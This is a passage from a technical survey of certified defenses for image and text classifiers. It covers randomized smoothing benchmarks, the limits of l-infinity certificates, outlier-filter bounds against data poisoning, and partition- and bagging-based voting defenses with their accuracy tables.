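| rRCM-B-Deep | 2025 | 100,000 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
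| Variable σ, fine-tuned | 2025 | 10,000 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Lei and colleagues report that rRCM beats Carlini's method at every radius, by 5.3% on average. But they compared it with their own rerun of that method, which used a smaller classifier and certified 61.0% of images at radius 0.5 instead of the original 71.1%. rRCM beats the original figures only at radii 1.5 and 2.0, by two to three points on 500 and 1,000 images, so those leads could be due to chance. rRCM is more clearly better in speed. With 10,000 samples, the smaller rRCM model took six seconds per image, compared with almost four minutes for the rerun.

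CIFAR-10 shows a similar pattern, here with 100,000 samples per image:

| Base model | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model and fine-tuned transformer, 2022 | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Diffusion model and fine-tuned Wide-ResNet, 2022 | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| rRCM-B, 2025 | 83.6% | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% |

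The transformer had been pretrained on a larger dataset, but the Wide-ResNet and its diffusion model learned from CIFAR-10 alone, so extra data doesn't explain why the 2022 method is still ahead at small radii. An older ensemble of ten classifiers beat all three at a radius of 0.75, with 52.4%. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, also smooth an ensemble, but train each member with a different amount of noise. They report higher certified accuracy on average than their baselines at larger radii, though each vote takes more computation as the number of members grows.

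*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a standard accuracy of 72.3% on ImageNet and certified accuracies of 32.7% at radius 1.5 and 24.8% at radius 2.0, all below rRCM's. Some of its other figures are hard to reconcile with the sampling cap. For example, it lists 5.42% of ImageNet images as certified at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25. That radius is 8σ, and certifying it with the standard algorithm would take about 10^16 unanimous samples per image. Either the method uses a different certificate, which would make the comparison with ordinary smoothing indirect, or these figures are too high.

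Smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images than the Lipschitz networks in the previous section. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images and Carlini's method certified 54.3%. However, LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic, and the classifier in Carlini's method benefited from pretraining on a larger dataset.

### The cost of sampling

*RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images with 100,000 samples each would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Larger base models and repeated denoising increase this time. In tests by Lei and colleagues, DensePure, which denoises in several steps and takes a vote for each noisy copy, needed 52 minutes per ImageNet image with only 10,000 samples. It certified 64.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 61.0% for the researchers' rerun of the single-step method.

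Two 2026 papers try to avoid most of these passes. *RRISE* trains a second model to estimate the radius, so that a new image no longer needs thousands of runs of f. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation and uses it to calculate the effect of noise directly. It reports certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing.

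Both approaches replace direct counts with estimates, which makes the guarantee harder to prove. An estimated radius gives as strong a guarantee as Cohen's algorithm only if its probability of error is bounded for every image, not just on average. A linear approximation also needs a bound on how much it differs from the real network.

### Why ℓ∞ attacks are harder

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 distance, and small ℓ∞ changes to every colour value can add up to a large ℓ2 distance. If an image has d colour values, an ℓ∞ limit of ε allows an ℓ2 distance of up to ε√d. For a 224 by 224 photograph, √d is 388, so covering an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if 100,000 noisy samples all received the same label, certifying that radius would take σ = 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. The radius of 0.64 in the ship example would cover ℓ∞ changes of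 less than half a colour step on such a photograph.

The difference is already large on CIFAR-10, where 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The variable-σ system of Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of images at 1.75, while SortNet certified 40.4% at 8/255.

The best type of noise depends on how one measures the attack. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derived suitable noise shapes for different distances. For ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes to all the input values, the best shape is a cube. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0, uniform noise in a cube certified 59.4% of images, while an earlier method with Laplace noise certified 38.8%, according to figures collected in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*.

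No similar improvement is available for ℓ∞ in high dimensions. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for a given lead of the top class over the runner-up, any noise that gives ℓ∞ robustness to every base model must have a variance of at least order dε² in 99% of the pixels. The standard deviation in those pixels must therefore grow at least as fast as ε√d, which is the rate for Gaussian noise. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for noise that is independent in each pixel, finding that Gaussian noise has essentially the best dependence on d.

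Blum and colleagues conclude that noise will eventually drown out the useful information in large images, but that may not follow if a larger image is just a sharper picture of the same scene. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate more noise. Reducing a 224 by 224 photograph to 56 by 56 averages 16 pixels into one, which divides the noise by four, and √d falls by the same factor. If the coarse picture is enough to identify the object, higher resolution alone doesn't make the problem worse. It doesn't make it easier either, and the CIFAR-10 results show that smoothing already performs poorly against ℓ∞ attacks on small images.

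Higher resolution may affect ℓ2 certificates as well. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the ℓ2 radius for any symmetric noise, equal to 5/√d times a distance that depends on how far the noise usually moves the image. Gaussian noise moves an image by about σ√d, so the √d cancels and the limit is roughly 5σ. The radius therefore shrinks with dimension only if σ has to shrink, which happens when the classifier can't tolerate more total noise in a larger image.

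*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) avoids some of the difficulty by reducing the dimension before adding noise. It projects each image onto a smaller set of directions that capture most of the variation in the data. Changes perpendicular to these directions disappear in the projection, so they can't affect the prediction however large they are. The 2020 limits don't rule out this gain, because they apply to noise that must work with every possible base model, including one that is sensitive to the directions the projection removes.

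## Outlier removal for linear classifiers, an early certificate against poisoned data

A certificate against poisoned data has to cover every model that training could produce. Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to do this for linear classifiers in 2017, the same year Reluplex appeared. Their method bounds the average error on test data, whatever points the attacker adds, but the bound depends on two assumptions that hold only approximately.

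### The filter and the attacker

The defender has n clean training examples, each labelled +1 or −1. The attacker knows all of them and the training method, and can add up to εn poisoned examples. With 13,007 clean examples and ε = 0.3, that is at most 3,902 poisoned examples, or 23% of the combined training set. The attacker can't alter or delete clean examples. Steinhardt and colleagues consider this realistic because many systems constantly collect new data from users, while changing stored data would require breaking into the system.

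Without a defense, even one extreme point can sometimes change a linear classifier arbitrarily. The defender therefore removes outliers with two filters:

- The **sphere filter** removes examples that are too far from the centre of their labelled class, which is the average of that class's examples.
- The **slab filter** measures distance only along the line between the two class centres.

The slab filter is useful because images have many dimensions. If clean images vary by about s in each of 784 pixel values, a typical image is about 28s from its class centre, so the sphere's radius has to be at least that large. An attacker could then move a point that whole distance towards the other class. Clean images vary much less in that direction, so the slab filter removes such points.

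The defender then trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier that predicts the sign of θ·x for an input x and weights θ. Training minimizes the hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − y(θ·x))

Here y is the label. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, and no example has a negative loss, so the average loss is at least the error rate, and any upper bound on the average loss is also an upper bound on the error rate.

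### Bounding the worst training loss

The defender wants to know the highest test loss that any attack can cause. Computing it directly is intractable in general, because each choice of poison leads to a different trained model. Steinhardt and colleagues replace the test loss with the training loss in two steps. They first assume that the test loss is close to the loss on the clean training data. They then add the loss on the poisoned examples, which can only increase the total because the hinge loss is never negative.

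Let F be the set of all examples that pass both filters. The attacker chooses poisoned examples P from F, and the defender then chooses the weights that minimize the total loss. The worst outcome for the defender is:

M = max over P of min over θ of [average clean loss + ε · average loss on P]

Reversing the order of the two choices makes the problem much easier. If the defender chooses θ first, the attacker does best by putting every poisoned example at the single point in F with the highest loss. The total is then:

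U(θ) = average clean loss + ε · highest loss in F

U(θ) is an upper bound on M for every θ. Training minimizes the total loss, so the trained model's total loss is at most θ's, and no poison from F can raise θ's total loss above U(θ).

For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers. Half the clean examples have x = 1 and label +1, and the other half have x = −1 and label −1. The sphere filter allows examples within 1.5 of their class centre, so the most harmful poison with label +1 is at x = −0.5. For θ between 0 and 1, the clean loss is 1 − θ and the loss on this poison is 1 + 0.5θ. With ε = 0.1:

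- θ = 0 gives U = 1 + 0.1 = 1.1
- θ = 0.8 gives U = 0.2 + 0.14 = 0.34
- θ = 1 gives U = 0 + 0.15 = 0.15

The last value is the lowest possible, so no attack can raise the training loss above 0.15 or the error on the clean data above 15%. An attacker who puts all the poison at x = −0.5 achieves exactly this loss. But the trained model still has θ = 1 and classifies every clean example correctly, because all of the loss comes from the poison.

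A good filter is essential here. If the filter allowed a point at x = −11 with label +1, the same amount of poison could change the trained weight to −1/11, and the model would misclassify every clean example.

### A bound and an attack from the same procedure

In a real dataset, θ has hundreds or thousands of entries, so Steinhardt and colleagues minimize U with online learning, which updates a model after each new example. The algorithm starts with θ = 0 and repeats these steps εn times:

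1. Find the example in F with the highest loss under the current θ.
2. Calculate U(θ) and keep the lowest value found so far, U*.
3. Add the example to a list of poison.
4. Adjust θ to reduce the clean loss plus ε times the loss on this example.

For a linear classifier, the first step is to minimize a linear function over the sphere and slab, which a standard solver can do. At the end, U* is an upper bound on M, and the list contains exactly as many examples as the attacker may add. Training on the clean data and this list gives a lower bound on M, because the list is one of the attacks that M covers.

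The gap between the two bounds is at most the algorithm's average regret. Regret is the algorithm's total loss over all steps minus the total loss of the best fixed θ chosen in hindsight. When the loss is convex, average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, so on a large dataset the attack nearly achieves the bound. A small gap means U* is a good estimate of M, but M may still be well above the worst test loss, as in the one-dimensional example.

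### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that clean training loss and test loss are close. An attack could violate it by making the model overfit, with a low loss on the clean training examples and a high one on new examples. Limiting the size of the weights prevents this. If θ has length at most ρ and every input has length at most R, then with 95% probability the two losses differ by no more than:

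ρR · (√(4/n) + √(log(20)/(2n)))

For 13,007 examples, this is about 0.028ρR, which exceeds 0.1 once ρR is above 3.5. The formula therefore gives a bound of a few percent only if the defender tightly restricts the weights. Steinhardt and colleagues also measured test loss directly, but only for the attacks they ran.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* found that stronger regularization, which restricts the weights by penalizing large ones, generally increased test error on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary emails when the defender used the sphere filter. A more restricted model was less able to fit both the poison and the clean data.

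The second assumption is that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. The calculation assumes the defender trains on all the clean data, but a real filter discards some of it. In the paper's illustrations, each filter's limit is at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each would discard 30% of the clean examples. If some of those examples are needed to place the boundary correctly, the actual model may do worse than the bound.

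These approximations make the result less strict than the certificates for single predictions in the earlier sections. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, warned that readers could misinterpret the word "certificate" because it has a strong meaning in complexity theory.

### Results when the filter knows the true centres

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an oracle filter, which uses the true class centres and so can't be distorted by poisoned data. Real defenders don't know these centres, but the oracle helps find weaknesses, since a dataset that is vulnerable even with the true centres is unlikely to be safe with estimated ones.

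The experiments used two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains the handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST. Dogfish contains 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from Google's Inception network. With 30% poison, the certified upper bounds on error were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. None of the attempted attacks raised the test error above 4% on either dataset.

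The attack from the online-learning algorithm reached the upper bound on training loss and did more damage than two simpler attacks. The first, which copied clean examples and gave them the wrong label, was too weak. The second adjusted the poisoned examples using the gradient of the test loss, and seemed to get stuck at poor solutions. On MNIST-1-7, the online-learning attack placed most of its poisoned examples around a single point at the edge of the allowed region.

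Text was much easier to attack. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 training reviews, labelled as positive or negative and represented by counts of 89,527 words. Adding 750 poisoned reviews (3%) raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite the oracle filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant words, which give the attacker more ways to get past the filter but don't move the classes further apart.

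The bounds are also looser for text because word counts have to be whole numbers. The upper bound allows fractional counts, so it remains valid but also covers reviews that nobody could write. Rounding the counts to create an actual attack made the poison less effective. The true worst case could therefore be well above the attack's result or well below the bound.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found similar differences between datasets when no filter was used. Adding 3% poison raised a support vector machine's error by 2.4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7 and by 31.9 points on Enron. The paper concludes that a dataset is harder to poison when its classes are well separated, each class varies little, and the range of allowed poison is small. On MNIST-1-7, the distance between the classes was 6.25 times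 the variation within them, compared with 1.18 times on Enron.

These results suggest that MNIST-1-7's low bound is partly due to the dataset, not just the filter. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters reduced the error under attack only from 34.8% to 28.8%.

### When the attacker can move the centres

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the attacker adds 30% poison, all labelled +1 and placed at x = −1.4. This moves the estimated centre of the +1 class from 1 to 0.1, so the poison is exactly 1.5 from the estimated centre and passes the filter. If the filter used the true centre, the attacker could place +1 poison no further out than x = −0.5. The extra distance raises the highest training loss the attacker can cause with +1 labels from 0.45 to 0.72.

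With two or more dimensions, the attacker can also rotate the line between the centres, which changes the direction the slab filter measures. Steinhardt and colleagues used this to place poison far outside the region that the original slab allowed. The results with each type of filter were:

| Dataset | Centres used by the filter | Poison added | Test error without poison | Highest reported test error under attack |
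|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |

With at most 5% poison, the estimated filter still protected both image datasets. The highest training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12, which implies an error of at most 12%. The oracle filter gave a stronger guarantee with six times as much poison.

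The calculation is also less rigorous for estimated centres. The filter depends on all the poisoned examples together, so the attacker's best choice is no longer a single point. For a support vector machine, four distinct points are enough, and a solver can find their best positions once the amount of poison at each is fixed. Steinhardt and colleagues chose these amounts by random sampling, which can miss the worst combination and make the upper bound too low. The theorem that guarantees a small gap between the bound and the attack also doesn't apply.

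In 2018, the same researchers tested stronger attacks on five filters, all fitted to the poisoned data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* reports that adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever filter was used. One of the attacks had little effect on MNIST-1-7, which is consistent with the earlier certificate.

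These experiments also revealed a weakness in the 2017 attack. It maximizes the total training loss, so it may produce poison that the model fails to fit while the loss on clean data stays low. This happened in the one-dimensional example. The improved version first chooses weights with a high test error, then selects poison that has a low loss under those weights, which pulls training towards them. Against a filter that removes high-loss examples, the improved attack raised the error on Enron to 23.7%, compared with 10.0% for the older one.

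### Why the method doesn't extend to deep networks

The bound M assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss. This is realistic for a support vector machine because its loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. A deep network's loss isn't convex, so an attacker may be able to steer training towards a poor local minimum. U(θ) would still be an upper limit on the lowest achievable loss, but the loss of the network that training produces could exceed it.

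Finding the most harmful example also becomes much harder with a deep network. The algorithm must maximize the loss over all inputs that pass the filter, which is the same kind of problem that neural network verifiers solve. But this set of inputs is far larger than the set of small changes to one image that verifiers usually consider, and the algorithm has to repeat the search for every poisoned example.

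The method can still cover a linear classifier trained on features from a fixed deep network, as it did with Dogfish. The guarantee then applies to poison in the classifier's training data, but not in the data used to train the network. Better features may also make the classifier harder to poison. When Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships, poisoning caused less damage as the network supplying the features improved.

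Even for a linear classifier, the certificate limits only average error and doesn't protect any particular prediction. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* cites an attack that may need only 50 poisoned training examples to change one prediction.

The defender also needs clean data to calculate the bound, and may have no way to tell which examples are clean at deployment. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore intended the method for comparing defenses on known datasets during design, not for guaranteeing the performance of a deployed model.

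## Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi introduced Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) in 2020. Unlike the outlier filters, it certifies individual predictions and works directly on data that may already contain poison. DPA splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each part and returns the label with the most votes. A poisoned example enters only one part, so it can change only one vote.

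### The method and its proof

DPA works as follows:

1. A hash function turns each training example into a whole number, and the remainder after dividing by k decides which part the example joins. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. A deterministic training procedure produces one model from each part.
3. Each model votes on the test image, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower index number wins.

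The hash depends only on the example itself, so adding or deleting one example never moves the others. Assigning examples to parts in turn wouldn't work, because one extra example near the front could shift every later example into a different part.

If the attacker inserts one example, only one of the k parts changes. Because training is deterministic, the other k − 1 parts produce the same models as before, so at most one vote changes. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Deleting an example also affects only one part, so r insertions or deletions can cut the lead by at most 2r.

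For example, 250 models could be trained on CIFAR-10, with about 200 images each. Suppose that on one test image, 150 models vote "ship", 60 vote "truck" and the other eight classes get five votes each. Ship leads by 90 votes, so 45 insertions can at worst produce a tie at 105 votes each. The prediction is certified for 45 insertions if ship wins ties, but for only 44 if truck does, since 44 insertions leave ship ahead 106 to 104 at worst.

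Replacing an image counts as two changes because the altered image usually has a different pixel sum, which moves it from one part of the data to another. This can change the votes of the models trained on those two parts.

The attacker can adjust a few pixels to choose which part of the data a poisoned image goes into. This doesn't weaken the certificate, which already assumes that every poisoned example does the most damage possible.

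The proof compares any two training sets, so the defender can start from the poisoned one. If the vote is certified for 45 changes and the attacker made no more than 45, training on the clean data would have given the same label. The argument also holds when the test image contains a backdoor trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) notes that DPA therefore protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger can't fool models trained on clean data.

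The proof requires only that each item the attacker can change belongs to one part of the data, so it doesn't depend on images or neural networks. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to the edges and labels of graphs, and other researchers have adapted voting to text generation.

### The original results

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In the table, the median certified count is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

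| Dataset | Parts (k) | Images per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
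| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

On MNIST, 448 changes amount to 0.75% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, nine changes amount to 0.018%.

No certificate can exceed k/2 changes, because the winning class can lead by at most k votes. More parts raise this limit but leave each model with less data, so the best k depends on the size of the attack. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compared 50 parts with 250 on CIFAR-10. At ten changes, 46.4% of test images were certified with 50 parts and 44.3% with 250. At 20 changes, the figures were 19.4% and 34.0%.

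The shortage of data matters much less if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case first learns general image features from the whole training set without labels. Each model then needs labels only for its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.02% accurate, twice as accurate as ordinary DPA, and the median prediction was certified against 392 changed labels.

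On the handwritten 1s and 7s, they gave each model only one label. The program sorted the images into two clusters, and each model used that label to name them. The vote had a certified accuracy of 95.5% even with 5,952 of the 13,007 labels changed. These label certificates don't cover an attacker who alters the images, because altered images could change the shared features or clusters and so affect every model.

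### Random subsamples instead of fixed parts

Bagging is an older method for improving accuracy, in which each model learns from m examples drawn at random from the full training set of n. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) showed that bagging also provides a certificate, even when the training procedure is random.

If the attacker replaces r of the n training examples, a random draw of m examples contains none of the replaced ones with probability (1 − r/n)^m. Only models whose draws include a replaced example can change their votes, and each can at worst switch from the winner to the runner-up. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as twice the share of affected models is smaller than the winner's lead in vote share.

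Suppose n = 50,000, m = 500, and 60% of all possible models vote "ship" while 10% vote "truck", a lead of 50 percentage points. Replacing 28 examples affects 24.4% of the models, so the prediction is safe, but replacing 29 affects 25.2%, which could be enough to change it. DPA with 100 parts of 500 images and the same vote shares would certify 25 insertions but only 12 replacements. Bagging certifies more replacements because it counts each one once. Jia and colleagues also proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the learner, using the Neyman-Pearson lemma as Cohen and colleagues did for smoothing.

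Nobody can train every possible model, so Jia and colleagues estimated the vote shares from 1,000 models. This makes the certificates probabilistic, with at most a 0.1% chance that at least one of the 10,000 test images receives a false one. Each additional sample requires training a new model, which takes more computation than the single pass through a trained network that randomized smoothing needs.

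Bagging certified 91.1% of MNIST images against 100 changes of any kind. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DPA with 1,200 parts certified 92.1% against 100 insertions or deletions. Covering 100 replacements requires certifying against 200 insertions or deletions, and DPA certified 86.5% at that level. On CIFAR-10, they report that DPA certified over 46% of images against ten insertions, while bagging certified under 40%. Part of that difference may come from the different networks the two methods used. Later defenses combine subsampling with noise.

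### Getting more from the same votes

Finite aggregation, from Wang and colleagues' 2022 paper, cuts the training set into kd small pieces and trains kd models on d pieces each. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data, and each example still affects 1/k of the models. With d = 1, finite aggregation is the same as DPA.

The advantage comes from knowing which models share a piece. Suppose d = 2, and an inserted image reaches one model that votes "ship" and another that already votes "truck". Only the first vote can help the attacker, so the lead falls by at most two out of 2k votes. DPA's certificate has to allow for a fall of two out of k. Finite aggregation adds up the possible damage from the r most harmful pieces, which is never more than DPA's certificate allows for with the same vote shares. The largest gains over DPA were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77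 on GTSRB, with almost no change in accuracy on clean training data. Finite aggregation requires training d times as many models.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead uses votes for losing classes. The first round selects the two classes with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

In the ship example, 40 models voted for neither ship nor truck. If 30 of them prefer ship, the second-round result is 180 to 70, which would take more than 55 insertions to overturn. But the attacker could also help two classes overtake ship in the first round and eliminate it, or help a third class overtake truck and then beat ship in the run-off. The certificate is based on the attack that needs the fewest insertions, so it rises from 45 insertions to 55 only if both of these other attacks need more than 55.

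These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with k = 50:

| Method | Models trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off, d = 16 | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
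| Boosted DPA with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

Boosted DPA trains d networks on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores, so that each part still has one vote.

Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 27 points over the previous best method, but that figure comes from the last row. With d = 16, the gain over finite aggregation is at most eight points. The run-off adds at most 3.7 points to boosted DPA on CIFAR-10, so most of the 27 points come from better base models. It is also unclear why doubling the number of seeds should help so much, since on GTSRB with 50 parts it raised certified accuracy at 20 changes by only 0.4 points.

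The run-off's more reliable advantage is that it needs no extra training. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, training took about three hours for DPA with a run-off and 47.3 hours for finite aggregation with d = 16. With 50 parts, DPA with a run-off used 1/32 of the training computation of finite aggregation with d = 32 and certified more images at 15 or more changes.

### How pessimistic the certificates are

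Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) use integer programming in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* to calculate how many predictions a single poisoned training set can change at once. This measures how much individual certificates overstate the total damage. Wang and colleagues found only a small difference for one insertion or deletion. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, DPA's individual certificates covered 67.85% of test images, while its worst accuracy under any single change was 68.79%. They did not make this comparison for larger attacks, where the difference could be greater.

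The certificates are also pessimistic because they assume that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. Wang and Feizi tested this assumption with a simple backdoor on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They put a black square on 32 training images and gave them all the same wrong label. Adding the square to test images then made a single model predict that label 70.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% for DPA with 16 parts. DPA resisted most of these attacks even though, with 16 parts, it can certify robustness to at most eight changes. With 128 poisoned images, however, the attack succeeded 83.5% of the time.

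A certificate can be larger if the defender can prove how much poison each model tolerates. In the ship example, the attacker has to change 46 votes to win. If changing any model's vote takes at least three changed labels, the attacker needs at least 138. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates such limits exactly for sufficiently wide neural networks. With robust base models, splitting the data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones. The paper also found that splitting doesn't always make full use of the base model's robustness. The method covers only changed labels and has not yet been extended to networks of ordinary width.

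### The lethal dose conjecture

Every method above loses accuracy when it divides the data further. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that all defenses face a similar limit. They conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs about n clean examples to predict a test input correctly, no defense trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones.

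More precisely, n is the smallest number of clean examples that lets some learner give the right label with a fixed probability, such as 90%. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and delete examples. The conjecture is that the attacker can reduce any learner's probability of giving the right label to that of a random guess by changing, on average, a number of examples proportional to N/n. If a CIFAR-10 image needs 200 training examples, N/n is 50,000/200 = 250. The actual limit could be several times higher or lower, because the conjecture doesn't specify the constant.

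The paper gives proofs for three simplified problems. The easiest to follow has m unrelated inputs, each with its own label, so a learner can know an input's label only by having seen it. A random training example contains that input with probability 1/m, so n is proportional to m. In a training set of N examples, the input appears about N/m times, and the attacker only has to corrupt those copies. The second problem is to match k groups of inputs to k labels. In the third, each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points. All three proofs exclude learners that ignore the training data, such as one that always answers "cat".

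The conjecture remains unproven for real images, and the proof for the Gaussian case has one gap. It establishes a lower bound on n and shows that an attack of the size corresponding to that bound succeeds. If the true n is much larger than the bound, the conjecture implies that a smaller attack would also succeed, which the proof does not show.

The conjecture seems to need an extra condition, such as a clear correct label for the input. Suppose a million training examples show the same image, with 51% labelled "ship" and 49% "truck". A learner needs about 2,500 of them to identify the more common label with 84% probability, so N/n is 400. But an attacker has to change about 10,000 labels to produce a tie in the full set. The ratio of 10,000 to 400 grows as the split gets closer to even, so a constant factor can't account for the difference.

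If the conjecture holds, DPA is close to the best possible defense. Splitting N examples into parts of size n gives N/n models. If the winning class leads by half the votes, the certificate is N/(4n), which is within a constant factor of the conjectured limit. Improving DPA would then require base models that learn from fewer examples.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as copies with shifted colours or rotations. They used ready-made sets of alterations and trained for more passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the improved models needed about half as much data to reach the same accuracy, so the researchers could double the number of parts, which roughly doubled the number of changes DPA could tolerate at a similar certified accuracy. On GTSRB, the models needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the tolerance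 more than tripled.

The apparent advantage of nearest-neighbour classifiers over DPA also fits this explanation, because it came from the learner rather than the defense method. These classifiers, which label an image by comparing it with similar training images, had tolerated far more poisoned data than DPA when the defender accepted low accuracy. When Wang and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method as DPA's base model, DPA became about as robust.

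### Too little data for each model

Starting from a pretrained model is another way to learn more from each part of the data. Jia and colleagues substantially raised bagging's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by using features a network had learned on ImageNet. As with the Dogfish features, the certificate doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data.

Without such help, large classification problems remain difficult. Wang and Feizi trained DPA on all 1.28 million images of the reduced ImageNet. They also made the networks narrower as k increased, because a model with less data needs less capacity:

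| Parts (k) | Accuracy without poison | Highest possible certificate | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 52.53% | 0 | 5.3 hours | 14.8 seconds |
| 3 | 35.92% | 1 | 3.7 hours | 28.9 seconds |
| 7 | 25.96% | 3 | 3.0 hours | 47.2 seconds |
| 16 | 18.29% | 8 | 2.9 hours | 119.4 seconds |

Training all the narrower networks took less computation than training one ordinary model, although classification took up to eight times as long. The narrower width probably accounts for little of the lost accuracy, because halving the width of a single model trained on all the data reduced its accuracy by less than two points. With the data split into 16 parts, each model had about 80 images per class, and even a unanimous vote could guarantee a prediction against only eight changes among the 1.28 million training images.

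## Noise added to the training set, and differential privacy

Bagging gives a certificate because each model is trained on only a random part of the training data. Adding noise to the training data can also give one. The proof behind randomized smoothing holds for any function with a noisy input, not just for a trained classifier, so *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* applied it to the whole pipeline. This pipeline is a function that takes a training set and a test image, trains a model and returns a label for the image. Noise in the training set protects against poisoning, and adding noise to the test image as well protects against backdoors.

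The difficulty is the cost, because every vote requires a new training run, as in bagging.

### Random label flips

The paper avoided this cost for attacks that change only labels. Suppose there are two classes and the defender flips each training label at random with probability q. If the attacker has changed r labels, the noisy labels follow a different distribution from the one they would have followed without the attack. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference as the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Only the r changed labels contribute to it, so it equals:

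r(1 − 2q) · log((1 − q)/q)

If a share p of the models votes for the winning class, the prediction is safe as long as this divergence is at most −½ log(4p(1 − p)). The number of changed labels it tolerates is therefore:

r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) · log((1 − q)/q)]

With p = 0.999, the certificate covers one changed label at q = 0.1, eight at q = 0.3 and 34 at q = 0.4. But more noise makes the models less accurate and usually lowers p.

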